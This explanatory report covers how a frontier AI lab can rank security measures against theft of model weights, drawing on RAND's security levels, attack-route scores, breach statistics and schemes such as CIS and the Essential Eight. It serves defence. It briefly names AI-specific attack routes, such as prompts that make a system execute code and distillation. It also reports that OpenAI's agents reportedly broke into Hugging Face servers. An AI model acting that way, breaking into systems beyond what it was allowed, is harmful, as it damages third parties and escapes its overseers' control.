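# Which security measures a frontier AI lab should put in place first when time is short

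## What is being protected, from whom, and why time is short

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most advanced AI models. Like any technology company, a lab has to protect its staff, offices, code and customer data. It also has files of a kind few companies own, which hold almost all the value of a very expensive product and work for anyone who has a copy. States have good reason to want those files. Some of the security work needed to keep a state out takes years, while new models arrive every few months, so a lab has to choose what to do first. That choice depends on what a thief needs, how capable the thief is, which ways in are open and how long the lab has.

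### Model weights and what a thief can do with them

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief with a copy of the weights can avoid these controls, as can users of models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says that once users have the weights of these published models, the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

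*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, set out scales and terms that later writers on the subject have largely kept. It lists only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND prices at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than training one, though these prices date from 2024.

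Model weights are valuable but comparatively easy to guard. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and stop. Hardly anyone needs to read them in full, because software can run the model for customers and for researchers testing its answers without letting them see or copy the weights. RAND contrasts the weights with the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise and which many more people must know to do their jobs.

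Know-how in general is even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, examines the techniques that make models better or cheaper. These are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A thief who steals a technique still needs computing power, data and engineers to turn it into a model, but the technique can remain useful across several generations of models, while stolen weights provide only one model. So it is not obvious that weights are more valuable in the long run. But a lab can defend weights sooner, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting them as the foundation for any protection of know-how.

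A lab cannot lock a model's weights away, because the model earns money only while it runs. Since a thief needs to succeed in only one setting, the model needs protection in all five that RAND considers: training, research, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers by the people, skill, time, money and existing access available for a single operation. Their scale of operational capacity runs from OC1 to OC5. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker level with the same number, so a system at SL3 should stop an OC3 attacker.

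| Step | Attacker (OC) | What the operation can draw on | What a system at the matching level (SL) can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, some infrastructure of their own | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
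| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Likely thwart most of these standard operations |
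| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access that the state has built up over decades | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations |

The assurance is weaker at the highest level, SL5, which requires only a plausible claim of protection. SL3 covers two very different kinds of attacker, outside criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Nevo and colleagues group them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

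The fourth row, OC4, is the most relevant to a lab that worries about states. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab can attract one without being a government's first priority. OC5 covers only the few targets that those governments want most.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

Nevo and colleagues then list 38 attack routes, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. They score how feasible each route is for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For each category, the table gives the number of routes and the scores for one of them. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the defenders do not yet know about. A stray copy is a copy of the weights outside the systems built to protect them.

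| Category | Routes | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Intentional backdoors in algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Stray copies | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
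| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Prompts that cause the system to execute code | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Outside code in the lab's own software | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

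The routes specific to AI include distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Most of the others would be familiar to a bank or a defence contractor.

Some attack routes are realistic only for states, such as placing a recruit among the lab's job candidates or getting past a building's physical access controls. Nevo and colleagues count about a dozen of these routes in their report's summary and eight in its body, while their table of scores shows at least nine. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no measures against any of them.

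Each score estimates the chance that one operation can carry out one step against an average technology company with no more than SL1 protection. Getting the weights may take several steps, so an attacker with a score of 5 on one of them could still fail. An attacker who tries a hundred times a year also has far better odds than one who tries once, so a score of 2 doesn't mean the weights are safe.

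The scores also rest on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion says 31), including six national security officials, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers asked them for estimates, showed them tentative scores to correct, and later brought them together in workshops. Seeing the tentative scores may well have pulled the experts' own estimates towards them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND calls the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. Any error in the scores carries over into the security levels, because RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong to each level. As a rule, a measure enters at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route it blocks.

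The scores are less trustworthy for state attackers, where expert opinion was most divided. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3, and about what SL1 and SL2 require. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, since capable attackers probably know methods that the experts do not.

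The categories of attack are separate paths to the same files, so heavy spending against hackers does nothing about a bribed employee or a forgotten backup. This conclusion holds despite the uncertainty described above.

### Where the labs stand

Outside estimates put the leading labs near SL3, but the evidence is thin. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but doesn't compare it with RAND's list measure by measure. The essay does point to a few stronger measures at Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a rule that lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. It also describes a cap on outgoing data, which Anthropic enforces in the network, though SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

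*After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, is more pessimistic. It says that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as to states. That would put most labs below SL3, which is defined as the level that likely stops crime syndicates. The memo gives no more evidence for its view than the essay does for its own.

Two years earlier, Nevo and colleagues had named eight urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully implemented. They included insider-threat programmes, which are part of the SL3 benchmark, so the labs of 2024 fell short of SL3 by RAND's own definition. That judgement at least drew on interviews with people who worked at the labs. Labs have added defences since, but the levels are cumulative. A lab with some SL4 measures and a gap in its SL2 measures has not reached SL3, because an attacker can use the gap. Until a lab has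 tested its own defences, a rating of SL3 is best read as an optimistic guess.

### What thieves have taken so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. The incidents that have become public since then did not involve stolen weights, as far as is publicly known.

RAND counts one certain earlier case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the day leaked permanently. It cites press coverage of a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and of a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both companies have also released weights deliberately, so these cases are weak evidence of how a closely guarded model would fare. They do show that a leak can't be undone, and that guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing once anyone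 can download the model.

Other lapses came closer to the labs' core technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained details of its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the source code of its Claude Code application became public by mistake. In April an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release. Unauthorised access to a model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer still runs the model and can cut the intruder off. But careless configuration and suppliers with access are both on RAND's list of routes to the weights, and neither the content management leak nor the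 April intrusion seems to have needed a state's resources.

A lab should take very little comfort from the lack of a confirmed theft, at least where states are concerned. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before discovery. Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence that criminals have not succeeded, because they would have reason to sell or publish what they took.

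### Why time is short

Models are improving faster than before. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. Rosen and Covino also give four months, though theirs may well be the same estimate. At that rate, capabilities rise eightfold in a year. Benchmark scores are an imprecise measure of a model's value to a foreign intelligence service, but a lab that plans its defences around its current model will soon have a much more attractive target to protect.

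Models' cyber capabilities make this worse, because they make the weights more valuable and help attackers steal them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after judging its cyber capabilities too dangerous for public release, and Rosen and Covino write that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly showed similar ones. In July OpenAI's own agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but Rosen and Covino expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments help.

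Unskilled attackers gain too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve a set of hacking exercises in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already. RAND's 2024 table gave amateurs 3 out of 5 for that route. That score is probably too low now, so a lab should be wary of any plan that relies on the low scores in the OC1 and OC2 columns.

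Defences, meanwhile, take as long to build as they ever did. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. A lab that began at once might therefore not have them until about 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a more hopeful view, maintaining that builders could construct highly secure facilities for running models today with proven technology. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, which suits national security work and pilot projects far better than a product with millions of users.

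How long a model needs protecting also matters. Rosen and Covino put China's AI ecosystem roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that is right, a stolen model would save a Chinese developer less than a year, and the theft would hurt most in the first months after training. Labs would then have less reason to spend heavily on guarding old models and more reason to have defences in place on the day training ends. A programme that reaches SL5 in five years will not protect the models a lab trains in the meantime. Their security depends on measures the lab can finish sooner, and Nevo and colleagues thought labs could complete most of their eight urgent measures within about a year.

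## How to rank security measures when time is short

A security team with more work than it can finish does better to weigh how much risk each measure removes against the work it takes and the date it takes effect than to rank by risk or ease alone. If the team always tackles the largest risk first, it may spend a year on one hard project while easy gaps stay open, and if it always starts with the easiest job, it may never get to the hard ones, some of which take years.

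### A procedure in five steps

1. List the attack routes. The 38 routes from RAND's 2024 report are a good start, though RAND doesn't claim that they are exhaustive. The lab adds any that only its own staff would know about, such as a half-forgotten server room.
2. Estimate, for each route, the chance that somebody steals the weights that way within a year.
3. List the measures that would narrow or close each route.
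4. Score each measure on the five points in the table below.
5. Sort the measures into two queues, one for work the lab can finish soon and one for work it must start now. Repeat the exercise whenever a large measure comes into force or a much more capable model is on the way.

| Score | What the team writes down | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | Percentage points off the yearly chance of theft | More risk removed moves a measure up |
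| Staff time | Months of work, and whose | Work that needs a few scarce specialists moves down |
| Lead time | Months from the decision to the day the measure is in force | Decides which queue the measure joins |
| Harm to research | How many researchers it slows, and by how much | Heavy losses move a measure down, or send it back for redesign |
| Dependencies | Other measures that cannot work without it | Moves a measure ahead of everything that needs it |

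Step two is the hardest. RAND's feasibility scores help, but they aren't yearly probabilities, so the lab has to adjust them for its own defences and for the number of attempts it expects. For example, if there are ten independent attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%.

An attack with a high market price may still be likely if the attacker is a state. RAND explains that a state can reuse tools it has already built, so its next attack costs far less than the market price.

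A team that scores each security measure only on the risk it removes by itself will undervalue those that other measures depend on. Many of RAND's experts independently stressed the importance of modern, well-built security infrastructure, which lets a team monitor its systems, add other measures and respond to incidents. RAND also describes gathering all copies of the weights onto a few controlled systems as a prerequisite for many other controls.

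The researchers who will have to work under a measure should estimate how much it will harm their research, ideally after one group has tried it for a couple of weeks. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. A badly designed restriction can also add risk, since a researcher who can't get work done may make a private copy of the files.

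The two queues need different sorting rules. The team can sort the work to finish soon by risk removed per month of staff time, after moving prerequisites up. For measures with long lead times, the latest safe starting date matters more. This is the date the lab needs the measure minus its lead time. If the lab needs a measure by the time its next model finishes training in twelve months, and the measure takes nine months, work has to start within three. Each queue also needs its own staff, or the lab will keep moving people from long-term work to emergencies.

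### An illustrative example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a lab estimates the yearly chance of theft at 20% through stolen staff credentials, 10% through an insider, 8% through a software flaw, and 4% through an account that a former supplier can still use. If the routes are independent, the weights stay safe only if all four fail, so the total chance of theft is:

1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 = 36.4%

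The total is less than 42%, the sum of the four figures, because adding them double-counts any year in which two routes succeed.

Suppose the lab could halve the risk from stolen credentials by building a restricted interface, which lets staff use the weights but not copy them. The total risk would fall by 7.9 points, to 28.5%. Closing the old supplier account would remove the smallest risk completely but lower the total by only 2.6 points, so judged by risk alone, the interface is about three times as good.

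Lead time changes the comparison. Say the interface takes nine months and closing the account takes one. In a twelve-month plan the interface then protects the weights for only three months, while in a three-year plan it protects them for 27 months out of 36. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the two measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Lead time | Cut in the chance of theft over 12 months | Cut over three years |
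|---|---|---|---|
| Build the restricted interface | 9 months | 1.9 points | 7.8 points |
| Close the old supplier account | 1 month | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |

Over twelve months the small job does slightly more good, but over three years the interface does more than twice as much. A lab that only planned twelve months ahead could postpone the interface every year if it kept finding small jobs to do first.

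Dividing by staff time makes this worse. If the interface takes 40 months of work and the account takes two, then over three years the interface removes about 0.2 points for each month of work, while closing the account removes about 1.6. Many small jobs could rank above the interface this way. Slow measures therefore need a separate queue, where they can start without outranking the quick ones.

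### When the attacker chooses another route

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the routes are independent, because a determined attacker who finds one blocked will try another.

In the extreme case, the attacker knows which route is easiest and uses only that one. The chance of theft in the example is then 20%, the figure for stolen credentials. Halving that risk brings the total down to 10%. Spending more to eliminate credential theft would not lower the total further, because the attacker could turn to an insider and still have a 10% chance. Under the original formula, the extra spending would wrongly appear to cut the risk by another 7.9 percentage points. Closing the supplier account would not help either, because this attacker would not use it.

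Real attackers fall somewhere in between. They rarely know which route is easiest, and a criminal gang might find only the supplier account, so closing it is still worth a month's wait and a little work. But the extreme case does show when to stop focusing on one route. A lab should reduce the risk from its worst route to about the level of the next worst, and then work on both.

A measure is harder to get around if it affects a step that most routes share. However attackers get in, they usually have to move terabytes of data out. An outbound limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. If it halved the risk from each of the four routes, the total risk would fall from 36.4% to 19.6% under the original formula. Against an attacker who always picks the easiest route, the risk would fall from 20% to 10%, and switching routes would not help. The limit would not affect some routes, such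 as carrying a disk out of the building.

The estimates are also guesses, so the decimal places in these totals mean little. Leaving lead time aside, the interface ranks above closing the account only if the true risk from the account is below about 11%. The lab guessed 4%, so the order would reverse if the true risk were three times as high. Errors of that size are quite possible when experts disagree as widely as RAND's did about what states can do.

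Several parts of the method are still useful despite both objections. Lead times are much easier to estimate than the chance of theft, because a lab can ask its suppliers and look at its own past projects. Dependencies are facts about the lab's systems, which it can check. A measure that ranks near the top under both optimistic and pessimistic estimates is a safe choice. If two measures rank close together, the lab can choose the quicker one without further debate. Even poor estimates are useful, because they expose disagreements. If one engineer puts the insider risk at 2% and another at 20%, they should find out why before they rank anything.

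### One level before the next

RAND's rule for ordering measures doesn't require probabilities. RAND generally recommends that an organisation have mature, effective versions of one security level's measures before spending on the next level, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. It makes an exception for organisations that need to climb several levels within a few years, which it advises to identify the higher-level measures they can't complete quickly and begin those in parallel. A frontier lab worried about attacks by states is clearly in that position, so for such a lab RAND's rule amounts to the two queues.

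The rule makes sense because a lab that completes a whole level doesn't need to know which of its measures matter most, and the experts agreed less about that than about which measures belong at each level. Their disagreements grew at the higher levels, but at SL3 they argued only over small changes to the list. The rule doesn't help a lab decide the order within a level, though, and RAND's overview of SL3 alone lists several dozen measures.

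RAND's eight urgent measures help to fill that gap. RAND (2024) lists them as follows:

- Write a security plan that covers all the ways somebody could reach and steal the weights.
- Move all copies of the weights onto a small number of controlled and monitored systems.
- Cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights.
- Harden the interfaces through which people and software use the model, so that nobody can copy the weights through them.
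- Set up programmes against insider threats.
- Build several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.
- Hire outside specialists to attack the lab's systems as the relevant attackers would.
- Use confidential computing, in which hardware keeps the weights encrypted and isolated while the model runs.

RAND singles out confidential computing as harder than the other measures, but includes it because of a strong industry consensus. It also gives three examples of longer-term work to begin soon: physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, special hardware that holds the weights while the model runs, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

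The list of eight is unranked and doesn't strictly follow RAND's own rule. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, and most of the other items to SL3. A lab that worked only from the list could build an advanced insider-threat programme before finishing basic SL2 work, such as frequent software updates. The list works better as a check on the lab's own ranking. If one of the eight ranks near the bottom, the team should be able to explain why.

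### How general security schemes set priorities

Ordinary companies face the same problem with less at stake, and several organisations publish schemes to help them. The three schemes below do not require a company to estimate the probability of an attack.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes the CIS Controls, a catalogue of 153 recommended safeguards. CIS divides them into three cumulative groups and recommends that every organisation start with the first, which contains 56 safeguards against the most common attacks. The second group adds 74 and the third adds 23. CIS sorts the safeguards by difficulty and cost, with the cheapest and easiest in the first group, according to its *Establishing Essential Cyber Hygiene* (2022). How far an organisation goes beyond the first group depends on its size, data, resources and likely attackers.

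Starting with cheap, common protections is sound advice for a lab too, but the first group is far from enough. CIS designed it for general, untargeted attacks, and it typically suits small and medium-sized companies with little security expertise. Only the third group aims to prevent sophisticated attacks or reduce their impact. A lab with valuable weights needs all three groups and much more, so the scheme mainly helps it check for missing basics.

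Australia's Essential Eight comes closer to RAND's rule. Its strategies include updating operating systems, making regular backups and using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency that developed it, defines levels of maturity for each strategy. ASD (2025) advises organisations to choose a target level and bring all eight strategies to the same level before raising any of them further.

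The reason for this advice applies directly to AI labs. ASD's *Essential Eight Maturity Model FAQ* (2023) describes an earlier approach in which organisations raised a few strategies to a high level and neglected others, which left their security unbalanced. ASD concluded that bringing all the strategies to the same level gives a more secure baseline. This is very likely true when an attacker can choose among routes, as the example above showed.

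ASD plans to replace the scheme with a broader series called the Essentials, and expects the work that organisations have already done to remain relevant, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The retirement isn't by itself evidence against the rule of keeping all the strategies at the same level.

The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) relies on evidence of real attacks. In 2021 it started a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and it ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws within set times, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* recounts. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and to defer work on lower-risk ones. The directive replaces the 2021 order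 and, as ExecutiveGov explains, sets the urgency of a fix by four criteria:

- whether the affected system is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue
- whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attacker would gain

A lab with no good basis for a percentage could ask similar questions about its own attack routes, such as whether outsiders can reach the route, whether anyone has used it against a comparable company, and whether success would lead straight to the weights or only to an ordinary laptop. Explicit permission to defer work also helps, because a busy team otherwise tends to do a little of everything.

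CISA's catalogue has important gaps for a lab worried about state attackers. It lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it and someone else has noticed, so it can't include zero-days. It also covers only software, not bribed employees or tampered equipment. Most advanced state operations never become public, so a lab that ranked all its security measures by known attacks would prepare mainly for criminals.

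### A ranking for the whole field

A more recent paper, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), tried to rank AI security work with explicit scores. The researchers began with interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added projects of their own and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts separately rated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts on each. The final list contained 68 projects.

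The researchers then converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the instructions the experts had received. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the credit for solving it.

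The two rankings came out very differently, as these scores show:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing for weights, code and other key parts | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
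| Government mechanisms for background checks on sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (realistic test attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Shared hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance. The shared hub scored less than a fifth as high on importance, but it ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it would take so little effort. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, but its cost-effectiveness was less than a hundredth of the hub's. Audit protocols did well on both measures.

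Small differences between the importance scores mean little. If one expert changes a rating from 4 to 5, the conversion adds 90 points to the sum, which raises the average of 14 experts by 6.4 points, or by more where some experts gave no rating. The top ten measures for importance span fewer than 12 points, so two such changes could reorder much of the list. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the panels were small, that they recruited experts through professional networks and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

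Some of the authors also have a financial interest in the results, which they disclose. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits to frontier labs, and two of those three co-founded it and own part of it. Irregular's researchers helped design the method, and red-teaming specifications and audit protocols both ranked among the three most cost-effective projects. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The scores came from the invited experts, and independent reviewers saw the disclosures before assessing the paper, so there is no particular reason to think the authors steered the outcome. But a lab should want other evidence before it moves red-teaming up its list because of this ranking. RAND's 2024 report is only partly independent evidence, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both it and this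 paper.

The bigger problem for a lab is that the survey ranks projects for governments, companies and researchers together. No lab can write a national deterrence strategy, and a shared hub of documents would do little to protect a lab's own weights in the next few months. The formula also lowers a new project's score when other groups are already working in the field, which is the wrong adjustment for a single company. Other groups' work on confidential computing, for example, makes the technology cheaper and easier for a lab to adopt.

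A lab can still borrow from the survey's design by asking different people to judge importance and effort, since a team that dreads a project may understate its value. It also helps to keep the two scores separate. A lab that sorted its work by cost-effectiveness alone would leave confidential computing until last, even though the experts agreed more closely on its importance than on that of any other project in the two top-ten lists.

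## The first weeks: finding every copy and closing the common ways in

A lab can finish a lot of security work within days or weeks, mostly with products it already owns or can buy. The table lists seven such jobs in a sensible order. Several can run at the same time, since the staff who hand out security keys are rarely the ones who manage the training machines. Logging comes last because it takes longest to do properly, but a lab should turn on a basic version immediately, because it can't log past events later.

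| Job | What it stops | What it depends on | How it commonly fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every copy of the weights | Nothing by itself, but the next two jobs need it | Permission to search all storage, including suppliers' | Teams forget backups and experimental versions | A later search finds copies that aren't on the list |
| Delete or move stray copies | Theft from poorly guarded systems | The list, with an owner for each copy | Old snapshots survive the deletion | A test restore brings the file back |
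| Gather the rest on a few monitored systems | Theft that nobody notices | Enough speed and space for daily research | Researchers make private copies to save time | Each new search finds fresh strays |
| Require hardware security keys | Phishing and the reuse of stolen passwords | One central sign-in system | Weaker backup methods stay available | People still sign in with text-message codes |
| Revoke old credentials | Break-ins through leaked or forgotten accounts | A record of what each account is for | Teams exempt automated accounts for fear of breaking something | Accounts have no owner or expiry date |
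| Patch exposed systems fast | Attacks through known flaws | A list of everything outsiders can reach | An update fails or misses a device | A scan from outside finds the old version |
| Keep logs that an intruder can't erase | Intruders covering their tracks | Separate storage with its own administrators | Machines stop sending records, or nobody reads them | A harmless test event raises no alert |

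### Finding and gathering the copies

A frontier model rarely exists as a single set of files. Training software saves snapshots of the weights in case a machine fails, engineers make compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and backup systems may copy all of these. Researchers also train variants. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that an inventory of internal models include:

- models built only for internal work, such as monitoring other models
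- "helpful-only" versions, which lack built-in safeguards and which staff use for research and safety tests
- models that researchers have trained to misbehave, for example by hiding their abilities, in order to study the behaviour
- versions with fewer restrictions, for vetted users such as cyber defenders
- versions trained further on dangerous material, to find out how much harm somebody could do with the model

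A thief might prefer some internal versions to the public model because their safeguards are already removed. These versions are also easy to overlook. According to the essay, a small internal variant may never go through the tests that determine how much protection a model gets.

The security team's inventory needs an entry for every stored copy, listing its location, its owner, the people and systems that can read it, and its deletion date. This is more detail than a lab would publish. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, groups internal models by name, so variants of Claude Opus 4.6 appear to share one entry, which may be enough for outside readers.

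Model weights are large, which makes copies easier to find. Engineers usually split them into many files, so the team should look for large folders as well as large files. Storage bills and records of big transfers can point to places that an automatic search doesn't reach. Asking the researchers also helps, and they will answer more honestly if the lab promises not to punish anyone for making a copy.

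This work comes early because monitoring and access rules only protect the systems where somebody has set them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of theft is 5% from the main store and 10% from each of three stray copies. If the risks are independent, the total is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.90³ = 30.7%

Halving the risk at the main store might take months of expensive work and would only lower the total risk to 28.9%. Deleting the three stray copies would lower it to 5%. If the security team didn't know about the stray copies, it would believe the total risk was already 5%.

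Before deleting a copy, the team can block access to it for a week to see whether any job still needs it. It can then delete the copies no job needs and move the rest to the controlled systems. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires the organisation to keep weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and to monitor copies across its network. SL3 adds machines used only for the weights, which may take longer to buy and set up.

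A thief needs only one copy of a model, so spreading copies around gives the thief more places to try without protecting any of them. Gathering them does mean that one break-in at the central store could yield several models. Accidental loss and sabotage are better reasons than theft to keep a second copy. In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes ransomware gangs that delete their victims' backups so that the victims can't recover without paying. Kutscher advises companies to separate backups from the company-wide sign-in system. A lab's backup of the weights needs this separation and protection as strong as the original's, including encryption. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a statement of common practice from the labs' industry body, recommends encrypting both stored weights and backups.

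### How intruders usually get in

Two large yearly reports give the best recent figures on how intrusions begin. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from roughly the year ending in autumn 2025. Its data came from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurance brokers and forensic firms. This section takes Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials from SecurityWeek.

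| First step of the intrusion | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Tricking staff | 11% by voice, 6% by email | 16% by phishing, 6% by pretexting (winning trust with an invented story) |
| Using stolen credentials | 9% | 13% |

The two sets of figures are close, considering how differently the organisations collected them. Mandiant's percentages cover only cases where investigators could tell how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Verizon's exclude accidents and deliberate misuse by staff, so a lab can't use them to judge the risk from employees or from mistakes like Anthropic's misconfigured content system.

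Stolen credentials matter more than the table suggests, because the table counts only the first step of a breach. Passwork, a software vendor, relays another Verizon figure that puts credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says that weaknesses in identity (accounts, credentials and permissions) played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations. The Verizon figure is the safer guide, because Palo Alto Networks uses a much looser test and sells security products. Even by that figure, a lab shouldn't put off sign-in security until it has finished patching.

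Most of the victims in these reports are ordinary companies, and most of the attackers want money. Verizon found a financial motive in 98% of breaches at financial firms and espionage in 3%. At manufacturers, the figures were 87% and 15%. State operations are probably undercounted. The reports are therefore good evidence about the criminals a lab will face but weaker evidence about foreign intelligence services.

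These figures also don't measure how many break-ins a particular defence prevents. A route can look unimportant because most companies already guard it well. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and Kutscher links the decline to better automatic defences. A lab that dropped its email filters because of the 6% would probably have more break-ins through phishing.

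### Signing in

A hardware security key is a small device that proves its owner's identity using a secret that never leaves it. Its reply works only for the real website's address, so an attacker with a fake sign-in page gets nothing they can reuse. A six-digit code is weaker because a victim can type it into the fake page or read it out to a caller, and the attacker can use it seconds later. RAND includes hardware keys in SL2, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing.

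Kutscher describes groups that get past multi-factor authentication by phoning IT help desks and persuading staff to let them in. If a caller can get a replacement key by giving a name and date of birth, an attacker needs only those details to get one. It is safer to replace keys in person, or to have a manager who knows the employee confirm the request by video. A sudden rise in replacement requests is a warning sign.

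Attackers also steal the tokens and cookies that websites issue after sign-in to keep users signed in. An attacker with a valid token may not need the key. Short expiry times limit the damage, and the Frontier Model Forum advises labs to avoid permanent credentials. Engineers may complain about signing in more often, but the lab can reserve the shortest expiry times for systems that lead to the weights.

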